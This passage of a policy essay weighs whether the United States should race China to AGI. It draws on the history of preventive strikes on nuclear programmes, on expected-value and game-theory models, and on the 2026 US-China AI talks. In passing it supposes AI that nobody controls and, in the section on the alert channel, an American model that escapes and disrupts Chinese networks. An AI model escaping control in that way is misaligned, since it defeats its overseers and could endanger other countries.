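| Sustained campaign against the whole industry | Only as part of a major war | A delay of perhaps years, with a grave risk of nuclear war |

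China could justify some attacks on weak evidence, but those would gain it little time. It could justify a campaign that might gain it years only if it were nearly certain that the United States was about to win, and its intelligence is unlikely to make it that certain. This makes repeated sabotage much more likely than a sudden strike on American data centres. MIRI is therefore right to doubt that sabotage can deny a rival progress, if denial means stopping the rival for good.

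A short delay could still be enough if China were close behind. If it were six months from catching up, a seven-month delay would put it ahead, provided that it kept working and escaped similar damage. On the table's assumptions, China could cause that delay by destroying half of the American developer's computing, or by other means with the same effect. If China were two years behind, it would have to destroy about 90%. A larger American lead would therefore make sabotage less useful to China, and a major war would be the only kind of attack that could close the gap.

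## What states did when a rival was about to get the bomb

Governments have faced a similar choice when a rival was building nuclear weapons. They expected the balance of power to shift, had poor intelligence, and could try sabotage or bombing before the rival finished. These cases are the closest historical parallel to AGI, but there are few of them. Only a few dozen countries have explored nuclear weapons, and two of them, Israel and the United States, carried out nearly all the attacks on nuclear programs outside ongoing wars. Leaders after 1945 also knew what the weapon could do, while nobody has yet seen what AGI would do.

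### Great powers that held back

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it could have tried to keep its monopoly by force. American officials feared that a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would dominate Europe and might one day launch a surprise attack. In 1949 a Pentagon committee studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the bombing would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. Deciding whether to attack also never seemed urgent. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the test would most probably come in mid-1953.

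Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that some prominent Americans still called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, after the US nuclear monopoly had ended. Truman's administration disavowed its navy secretary's public call for preventive war. Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether the United States owed it to future generations to fight before the Soviet arsenal grew, but his government ruled out preventive war in 1954.

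China's programme brought Washington closer to acting. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. According to one adviser, John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. His officials worried that China's neighbours would drift away from the United States, and that India and Japan would want bombs of their own.

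In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to put pressure on China, including propaganda, a blockade, sabotage by Nationalist Chinese from Taiwan, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. Even General Curtis LeMay, who was usually willing to bomb, called overt force unrealistic, though he thought it would work better with Soviet approval. By December the chiefs had a plan for conventional air strikes, but it needed so many flights that they proposed looking into a nuclear attack instead.

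Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, did much to calm the debate. He concluded in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would delay the Chinese bomb by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China.

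The Soviet Union refused to help when Washington asked in 1963 and again in September 1964. That month, with an election weeks away, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to let the test happen rather than make an unprovoked attack alone.

An attack on China's nuclear program would have relied on bad intelligence. The CIA assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. The bomb actually used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had said in his study might be impossible to complete. He thought saboteurs from Taiwan could conceivably destroy the Baotou plant, but it made uranium compounds, and Lanzhou would have kept running. On 15 October 1964, the day before China tested its bomb, CIA scientists wrote that a test could come at any time and predicted one within six to eight months.

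Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good, since China did not use its new weapons to attack its neighbours. They are probably right, though India tested a nuclear device in 1974, so the fear that the bomb would spread had some basis.

The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 is the closest parallel to a US-Chinese confrontation over AGI, because both sides had nuclear weapons, although China had very few. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a disputed river island in March. Moscow feared that China, whose leader spoke lightly of nuclear war, would attack again along their enormous border. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear sites.

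Fuhrmann counts 1969 as a case in which Moscow seriously considered attacking China's nuclear weapons. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow meant its threat to do so. An attack could have missed some of the weapons and started a long war with the world's most populous country, and the Nixon administration made clear that it would not approve. China agreed to border talks that autumn, so the threat may have been useful to Moscow without an attack.

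### Attacks and their results

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and brought another Holocaust. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not strike back at the time. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona in response, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest.

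Analysts still disagree about how much the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program. It removed Iraq's most obvious route to plutonium, but the reactor was under international inspection, which would have made it hard to use for weapons. Iraq then secretly put far more people and money into enriching uranium. During the 1991 Gulf War, American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear sites partly because the United States did not know they existed.

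Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 is the clearest success. Israel had first asked George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from attacking a country without warning. After the raid, Syria bulldozed the remains and did not retaliate, and few governments complained. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, which made it easier for Syria to do nothing. Syria is not known to have tried again. It had depended on North Korean help to build a single reactor, and from 2011 it was in a civil war.

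Sabotaging Iran's programme had more mixed results. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years.

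Hackers linked to Iran later disrupted American banks' websites and wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company, though nobody can be sure how much of this was revenge. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by the time it accepted limits in a 2015 agreement. In April 2021, two days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran announced it would enrich uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

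Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined nine days later. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the programme back by one to two years, yet the United States and Israel attacked again eight months later, in February 2026. Iran's retaliation this time included the drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf.

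The bombing damaged Iran's nuclear plants more than its uranium stock. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that experts warned Iran might still have enough 60% uranium for up to ten bombs, after further processing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg on the day of the first Israeli attack. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency cannot determine how much there is now or where it is.

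It is too early to tell whether Iran will try harder. In October the agency's head saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged sites, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But his inspectors had been unable to verify the programme for over a year, so he might not know about new sites. Like the uranium, a trained AI model could survive the destruction of the plant that made it, and the attacker might then find it harder to learn what the rival was doing.

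### What the statistics show

These cases are famous partly because something dramatic happened, or nearly did. To look for a more general pattern, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. (Kreps is the same Sarah Kreps who thinks a faster AI race might be safer.)

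Researchers found that states are more likely to attack a rival when they think it might use the bomb or behave aggressively in other ways. A history of violent conflict between the two countries is an important sign of that threat. Its estimated effect in one of their models is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Other researchers later reproduced these numbers from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test the pattern on new cases.

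Fuhrmann and Kreps found no support for the common view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters these attacks. States will accept serious consequences if the threat seems great enough. This weakens the case for relying on deterrence to protect an AGI project, but the countries attacked could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Attacks on nuclear programs are also rare. An article on the political science site Good Authority, published before the 2025 strikes on Iran, counted only two in peacetime since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Most of the others came during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's repeated bombing of an unfinished Iranian power station in the 1980s. China and the United States have not fought each other since the Korean War, more than 70 years ago.

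Fuhrmann adds that every country attacked to stop it from getting nuclear weapons was undemocratic. He suggests that democracies seem less threatening because legislatures and courts restrain their leaders. That might protect the United States from other democracies, but China's leaders would probably find those restraints less reassuring.

### When the programme is hidden

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), argue that secrecy is the source of the danger. If a state could see its rival start to build a weapon, the threat of attack would deter the rival from starting. But if the rival might build one secretly and reveal it too late to be stopped, the state may attack without firm evidence. They also find that the more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit countries that were not arming. Their example is Iraq in 2003, where American forces found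 no active nuclear programme.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models how one state's suspicion of a rival's nuclear programme grows over time. The programme has to pass through an early stage and a late stage before it produces a bomb. The suspicious state sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached, but often learns nothing. It usually waits, and attacks when it discovers that the programme is in the late stage or when it has gone too long without news.

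Suppose the programme has a 20% chance each year of moving from the early stage to the late one, and a 20% chance each year of getting from there to a bomb. It could do both in the same year. The watching state starts out certain that the programme is in the early stage, then learns only that there is still no bomb. Bas and Coe's formula puts the chance that the programme has reached the late stage at 17% after one year, 38% after three and 50% after five. A state that attacked after five years because it assumed its rival had reached the late stage would be wrong half the time.

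In the model, the watching state also attacks sooner, and more often by mistake, when the expected shift in power is larger or war would be less damaging. The same is usually true when the programme can advance much faster. Better monitoring reduces mistaken wars, but it often makes war more likely overall because the watching state more often catches a programme in its late stage.

These results suggest that a fast AGI programme with huge expected benefits would give China reason to act early and on poor evidence, though the severe harm from a war with the United States would be a reason to hold back.

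### Which rivals were attacked

The table compares the main cases outside continuing wars, leaving out Stuxnet.

| Possible attacker and target | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Could it hit back hard? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Not until 1949 | Yes, in western Europe | No |
| US and China, 1963–64 | No | Yes, at Taiwan and US bases | No |
| Egypt and Israel, 1967 | Perhaps one or two | Yes | No |
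| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Yes, a few | Yes | No |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | No | Not easily while fighting Iran | Yes |
| India and Pakistan, 1982–87 | Probably not at first | Yes | No |
| US and North Korea, 1994 | Perhaps one or two | Yes, by shelling Seoul | No |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | No | To some extent | Yes |
| Israel, the US and Iran, 2025–26 | No | Yes, though Israel had weakened it | Yes |

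The attackers struck only weaker states without nuclear weapons. But several other states without them escaped attack, apparently because they could do serious damage in other ways. This seems to conflict with Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that the threat of retaliation does not deter. The conflict may arise partly because they studied attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out, and a government can plan a strike in detail and then drop it for fear of the consequences. Nine well-known cases cannot overturn a larger study, but Fuhrmann also says the likely military consequences helped to keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea.

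Every state that attacked already had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep a hostile state from getting them. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a war over AGI is more likely to come from a state protecting its monopoly. The main evidence against this view is the United States after 1945, which had a true monopoly and did not go to war to keep it.

A Chinese attack on an American AGI project would be more like the attacks planned by states that were behind their rivals in developing nuclear weapons. Egypt planned to destroy Dimona during the crisis of 1967, and Pakistani officials considered hitting Indian nuclear sites in 1984, but neither country attacked.

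Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. A later Indian plan was not carried out either, partly for fear of international condemnation. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of them every year since 1992. They did this despite deep hostility, which gives some support to Mazarr's idea that Washington and Beijing could promise not to attack each other's AI. But the agreement only covers sites that each side has declared.

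### How AGI differs

Both the United States and China have large nuclear arsenals, and the only similar case here is from 1969, when China's arsenal was tiny. No bombing took place then, so the record suggests that a missile strike on either country's AI would be very unlikely. The record is less reassuring about sabotage, since press reports in 2017 described an American campaign to make North Korean missile tests fail, even though North Korea already had nuclear weapons.

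Governments ran the nuclear programmes, whereas private companies are doing most of the work on AGI. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility to destroy, but the American AI industry has several leading companies and many sites. A government that wanted to reassure a rival would also have to control companies with their own plans and investors. It could promise restraint honestly and still not know exactly what each company was doing.

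Civilian use gave nuclear facilities little protection. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and the Iranian power station that Iraq bombed was meant to produce electricity. AI is much more widely used, so an attack on a large data centre could disrupt hospitals, banks and businesses in many countries, and might bring more condemnation than the raid on Syria did. But AI's wide use also makes a bargain harder. North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its reactors in exchange for fuel and safer reactors, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to freeze a technology that much of its economy may depend on.

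AGI may arrive without any signal as clear as a nuclear test. Eleven American stations picked up the electromagnetic pulse from China's first explosion, and within four days analysis of the debris had shown that the bomb used uranium. American officials then knew it was too late to prevent a Chinese bomb, even if some still wanted to attack.

Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns immediately when a state gets the bomb. Without that assumption, after five years of silence in the earlier example, the chances that the programme is still in the early stage, has reached the late stage or has already succeeded are about a third each. An attack would be both necessary and in time only if the programme were in the late stage. A cautious government might therefore do nothing, but a frightened one might still attack, hoping that its rival had not yet put the new technology to use.

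The stakes might also be higher with AGI. Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable, but the United States learned to tolerate it because it made China safer from attack without letting it dominate other states. Nuclear weapons have mostly helped weaker states hold off stronger ones. Many people fear that AGI would instead let the strongest state overcome everyone else's defences. If Chinese leaders came to believe that, they would find an American AGI much harder to tolerate than the United States found the Chinese bomb.

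## How the risk of attack changes the value of racing

The nuclear record suggests that China would be much more willing to sabotage an American AGI project than to bomb it. Whether Washington should race also depends on how much harm an attack would do. Even a very unlikely attack may be too great a risk if it would lead to nuclear war, while a likely one may be tolerable if it would do little harm. The decision also depends heavily on how good the alternative to racing is.

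### The break-even probability

Four quantities are enough for a first calculation:

- R is the value of racing if no attack comes. It already allows for the other ways a race could go wrong, such as coming second or losing control of the AI.
- N is the value of the alternative, which might be an agreement with China or just a slower pace.
- K is the value of what is left after an attack.
- q is the chance that racing provokes one.

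On average, racing is worth (1 − q)R + qK. It beats the alternative only if

q < (R − N) / (R − K)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which is the extra value of racing if nobody attacks divided by the value an attack would destroy. The table's values of 60 for R and 45 for N are illustrative, since nobody can measure the real ones.

| Kind of attack | K | Racing is worth more only if q is below |
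|---|---|---|
| Sabotage that only delays the programme | 20 | 37.5% |
| Strikes that lead to a limited war | −100 | 9.4% |
| Nuclear war | −1,000 | 1.4% |

With these values, a one in three chance of sabotage would be acceptable, but a one in fifty chance of nuclear war would not.

The risks of different kinds of attack need to be considered together, because racing can be a net loss even when each risk is below its own limit. Suppose racing brings a 30% chance of sabotage, a 3% chance of a limited war and a 0.3% chance of nuclear war. Each figure is below its limit, but the expected losses are 12, 4.8 and about 3.2. They total about 20, which is more than the gain of 15 from racing.

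Holding back may not be safe either, because China could mistake ordinary commercial growth for a bid for dominance. If holding back also carried a 2% chance of an attack, with K at −100, it would be worth 42.1 instead of 45. Racing would then be the better choice up to an attack risk of about 11%, rather than 9.4%.

People disagree most about N. Someone who expects restraint to leave China in charge might put N at 0, and would then accept up to a 37.5% chance of a limited war. Someone who expects a race to end in AI that nobody controls might put R at 40, which is below N, and would then reject racing even if there were no chance of attack. So two people can agree about the danger from China and still disagree about racing.

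### A bigger prize is also a bigger threat

A larger prize can make racing a worse choice because it also raises q, the risk of attack. Much of what the United States hopes to win is what China fears to lose. With K at −100, raising R from 60 to 100 lifts the limit on acceptable risk from 9.4% to 27.5%, but q may rise past that limit. Suppose q is 5% when R is 60 and 30% when R is 100. Racing is then worth 52 for the smaller prize and 40 for the larger one. Holding back is worth 45, so racing is the better choice only for the smaller prize.

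An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes an extreme version of this argument. It says that in a strict winner-takes-all race, a government may consider losing worse than destruction, so the threat of destruction no longer deters it. The Manhattan Trap follows the same logic, in that the belief that justifies an American race also justifies a Chinese attack. Few governments have acted on such a belief, but q rises with R even if the belief is only slightly true.

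Some of the prize would not come at China's expense. New medicines and cheaper energy would raise R without alarming other countries much, whereas the ability to find Chinese submarines would raise R mainly by frightening China's government. A racer who cares chiefly about growth could therefore give up some of the military advantage and lose little of R.

The risk of attack also depends on timing, because China cannot react to a bid it has not noticed. Delaney thinks that if AI took months or years to reach superintelligence, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough might catch China off guard, but he would be surprised by one, given how steady progress has been. Like Fearon, he doubts that even a superintelligence could easily neutralise nuclear weapons. If he is right about that, racing is less likely to provoke an attack and less likely to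 bring dominance.

### A model of two racing countries

The break-even formula treats China's behaviour as a single number. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, instead let two countries respond to each other's incentives. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them will be first to build AGI. The model has four variables:

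- A is the payoff to the country that builds AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which adopts AGI later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half.
- c is a cost that both countries pay if either of them accelerates.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country can then expect these payoffs:

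| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the rival stays at the baseline. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. The gain is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the price is c. Accelerating pays if

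(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival accelerates, matching it raises the chance of coming first from x to 0.5, which brings the same gain as before. This time matching adds no loss, because both countries incur c whether or not the second one accelerates. As long as A is larger than B, the best response to acceleration is always to accelerate.

When the inequality holds, each country accelerates regardless of what it expects the other to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off by c if neither accelerated. When c is larger than the gain, the countries are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable.

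If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80, or 16, before subtracting c. A country whose rival holds back gets 60 if it also holds back. If c is 10, it gets 66 by accelerating, so it races. If c is 20, it gets only 56 by accelerating, so it holds back.

Even then, holding back is the better choice only if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will do the same. That threshold is the gain divided by c, here 16/20. If c were 160, the threshold would be 10%. Verification therefore matters most when the shared danger is only slightly larger than the gain from racing. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation will need reliable ways to share information and check commitments.

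### Where the model puts the risk of war

In this model, c combines several dangers, including conflict between great powers, misuse of AI, and AI that nobody controls. It falls equally on all the countries, and only when AGI arrives. The model therefore leaves out an attack meant to stop AGI from arriving, which would mainly harm the racer and could change which country gets AGI first.

Suppose we add to the model a chance q that a country accelerating alone is attacked, and that an attack lowers its payoff by 160, the difference between R and K in a limited war. Accelerating alone is then worthwhile only if 16 is greater than c + 160q. With c at 10, a q of just under 4% is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If accelerating alongside a rival also added more than 10% to the risk of attack, matching the rival's pace would no longer be worthwhile, a result the original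 model cannot produce.

The model also assumes that B is positive, meaning that the country that comes second still benefits from AGI. Chinese leaders who feared for their survival would put B far below zero. If B were −100, the gain from accelerating would rise from 16 to 40. In the model, that fear can only make a country more eager to race, but a country too far behind to catch up might attack instead. If coming second were better than coming first, because the follower could copy the leader's work cheaply, neither country would want to accelerate.

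Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, with AGI arriving at random in one of them and the countries earning something from ordinary AI until then. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because each country can then threaten to race if the other starts. In one hypothetical case, each country earns 3 per round from ordinary AI if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country racing alone earns 5. With A, B and x as before and c at 10, the threat sustains restraint if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 80%, because a country that starts racing will probably have won before its rival can respond.

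The model keeps the chance of AGI the same in every round. In a real race that chance would presumably rise, so an agreement that worked for years could collapse near the end of the race. The model also assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards, but American and Chinese policy gives little reason to expect this.

### When the players can hurt each other

Countries in that model choose only their own speed. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the RAND paper that Tsinghua's researchers summarised, allows them to damage each other. In its single-round game, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium because each country does better by sabotaging the other, regardless of what the other does.

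In a simple example of this pattern, each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. This depends on sabotage having small downsides compared with the advantage it brings. If it reliably drew a reprisal that lowered the saboteur's payoff by 5, neither country would sabotage a cooperative rival, so the result is strongest for covert operations and weakest for missile strikes.

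Taken literally, Root's first result weakens one argument against racing. If China would sabotage American AI even when the United States cooperated, holding back would not prevent the sabotage. Suppose there is a 30% chance of sabotage either way, and sabotage leaves the United States with a payoff of 20. Racing is then worth 48 and holding back 37.5. The risk of sabotage is a reason not to race only to the extent that racing makes sabotage more likely or more harmful.

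Root then adds complications, and finds that the first three make the rivalry less stable.

**Wonder weapons** are destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. They raise the reward for getting ahead and the penalty for falling behind, so states have more reason to sabotage their rivals and to fear being sabotaged. This effect depends on one side getting such a weapon before the other can counter it. If Fearon is right, AGI cannot produce the most alarming wonder weapon, one that reliably disarms a nuclear power, though governments could still fear it.

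**Repetition** is more surprising, because repeated encounters often help rivals cooperate. Abraham and colleagues find that they can do so here too. The difference probably lies in what carries over between rounds. A country can punish cheating in the next round if each round starts afresh, but if an early lead makes later leads easier, the victim may never be strong enough to do so. A known end date also undermines cooperation. Nobody can be punished after the last round, so countries expect cheating in that round and have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

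The risk of attack is greater if striking first is an advantage, because each side may strike to pre-empt the other. Suppose a country loses 40 by striking first, 100 if its rival strikes first, and nothing if both hold back. Striking first has the lower expected loss if the country thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to strike. If a wonder weapon raised the loss from 100 to 400, that threshold would fall to 10%. Forces that could survive a surprise attack would raise the threshold again.

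Root's last extension adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI, which could make cooperation worthwhile. If each round of unrestrained rivalry carried a 5% chance of a shared catastrophe, the chance would be about 10% after two rounds and 40% after ten. But both governments would have to believe in the danger and think cooperation would reduce it. The cooperation Root describes would also support the narrower aim of nonproliferation, since Washington and Beijing could keep dangerous AI away from terrorists while still racing each other.

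### What a racer can change

The United States could alter most of these terms by racing differently. The table shows the likely effects.

| Choice | R, if no attack comes | K, after an attack | q, the chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicise the bid | Higher, if it attracts money and talent | Little change | Higher |
| Hide the bid | Lower, because secrecy slows research | Little change | Lower unless the secret leaks |
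| Concentrate the work | Higher, because training is faster | Lower | Higher |
| Disperse the work | Lower | Higher | Probably lower |
| Harden data centres and networks | Lower, because of the expense | Higher | Lower once finished, perhaps higher before |
| Offer assurances | Little change | Little change | Lower if China believes them |
| Accept verified limits | Lower | Little change | Much lower if the checks work |

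Keeping the bid secret could raise or lower the risk of attack, depending on how likely China is to discover it. If China would certainly notice an open bid and had an 8% chance of attacking it, q would be 8%. China might have a 20% chance of attacking a hidden bid that it discovered, since concealment suggests bad intentions. Secrecy would then reduce the risk only if the chance of discovery were below 40%. An American project of that size, at companies with lax security, would struggle to keep the chance that low.

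Hardening might make an attack more likely while it is under way. With q at 8% and K at −100, racing is worth 47.2, slightly more than the alternative. If stronger defences raise K to −60 and, once complete, cut q to 5%, racing is worth 54. But if China sees that its last chance to stop the project is disappearing, q might reach 15% during construction. Racing would then be worth only 42 in that period, even if K had already risen to −60. Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium and the AGI Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller both rely on resilience, so they work best if the United States builds it well before anyone thinks AGI is close.

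The choice of where to build data centres creates another conflict. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that a government can make a threat of retaliation more believable by putting likely targets near civilians, because a strike would then be more likely to escalate. Supporters of MAIM want data centres far from cities so that a strike kills few people. Compared with sites near civilians, remote sites make an attack more likely but less harmful if it comes. A country that wants above all to avoid catastrophe should probably prefer remote sites, even if that means a few more attempts at sabotage.

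The forces that let the United States punish an attack on its AI would also let it attack China's, so preparing them may convince Beijing that it faces the greater danger. A precise red line could make the threat of punishment clearer, but China would also learn from it how far it could safely go.

Mueller considers several ways to reassure China. Sharing technology could give China a stake in American success, though it might also help China to attack. Even an international AI project that excluded China might reassure Chinese leaders somewhat if they expected America's allies to restrain Washington. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave. A yearly supply of chips or access to models would therefore work better than a single large concession, which China could accept and then ignore.

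Private companies may not cooperate, because they would pay for duplicate sites and tighter security while much of the benefit would go to the country as a whole. Mueller expects them to resist measures that reduce efficiency unless someone convinces them of the need. The US would also find it hard to reassure rivals by deliberately leaving its AI vulnerable, because American AI is large, has many backups and mostly belongs to companies.

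Verified limits could be worth more than any of these protections. If a limit reduced R to 55 but cut q to 1%, the limited programme would be worth about 53 with K at −100. That programme would then replace the previous alternative to an all-out race, and a better alternative lowers the risk a racer should accept. With N at 53, the highest acceptable q for racing without limits falls from 9.4% to about 4.4%.

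### Arms control in the dead zone

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that limits on AI would be extremely hard to verify. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it combines two problems. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same, so inspectors would have to examine algorithms, training data and how a system operates. AI is also used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that inspectors would learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

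Nuclear inspections avoid the second problem because an inspector in a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, at least for the large general-purpose models that matter most here.

They expect AI to blur the line between military and civilian uses of other technologies too. An AI-guided cargo ship could carry missiles, need no crew quarters, and look like any other merchant vessel. But political choices can restore the distinction. American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets were at first deployed in similar ways in the 1960s. The militaries then put their missiles in hardened underground silos, while the civilian agencies kept their liquid-fuelled rockets above ground and designed them to lift heavy loads, so observers could soon tell the two apart.

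Vaynman and Volpe propose a similar arrangement for AI. An "AI cartel" of leading states and firms would require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on distinctive hardware or produce explanations of their decisions that inspectors could check. Members could withhold military AI from countries that refused to comply. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from valuable markets. The cartel would need several members because Vaynman and Volpe think AI is too widespread for the United States to impose rules by itself or settle them with China alone.

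Watermarking military AI systems might make an arms race in drones or missiles easier to manage, but it would do much less about a bid for AGI dominance. Beijing would fear what a general model could do, and an American company could train that model in a civilian data centre without marking anything as military. The absence of a watermark would not show that the model will stay civilian. The proposal also assumes that the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly visible. Under those conditions, an attack would be unlikely anyway.

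A limit on computing power would avoid part of the dead zone, because inspectors could count chips without deciding whether their use was civilian or military. MIRI's researchers prefer this approach for that reason. The limit would still have to account for better algorithms, and it would restrict ordinary businesses as well as dangerous projects. But Vaynman and Volpe's argument is weaker against it than against an attempt to separate good uses from bad.

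### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders have begun with much less ambitious measures. In May 2026, Trump and Xi told their representatives to set up a channel for talks on AI. They reached a more definite agreement during Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

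*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement that called the US-China talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a statement from China's State Council that called them an AI dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House claim that both leaders had agreed to use the American term. Under either name, the talks cover AI in general.

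Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that the US and China planned to share methods for testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". It also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

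An alert channel could reduce the risk of attack in some situations. If an American model escaped and disrupted Chinese networks, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing decided that it was under attack. If a Chinese data centre failed for no obvious reason, Beijing could ask Washington whether it was involved. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), nobody had said publicly as of 17 November who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A warning about an accident also wouldn't help if Beijing objected to the American project because it was succeeding.

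Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both countries honoured the agreement, it could lower the risk of a machine turning a false alarm into a war. But it does not restrict what either may build, and the dead zone makes compliance hard to check, because a human who approves whatever the AI recommends is still formally involved.

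Trump and Xi were further apart on broader rules. Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). As the leader, the United States has more to lose from a limit, and China would gain from slowing it down. Xi's appeal is therefore only modest evidence that he shares American worries about losing control of AI.

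The tone in Shenzhen was warm, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). By the next day, analysts were citing new American curbs on AI chips as a test of the truce (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Such curbs may help the United States stay ahead, which raises R, but they also give Beijing a reason to think that Washington is using the talks to manage accidents while still pursuing a decisive lead.
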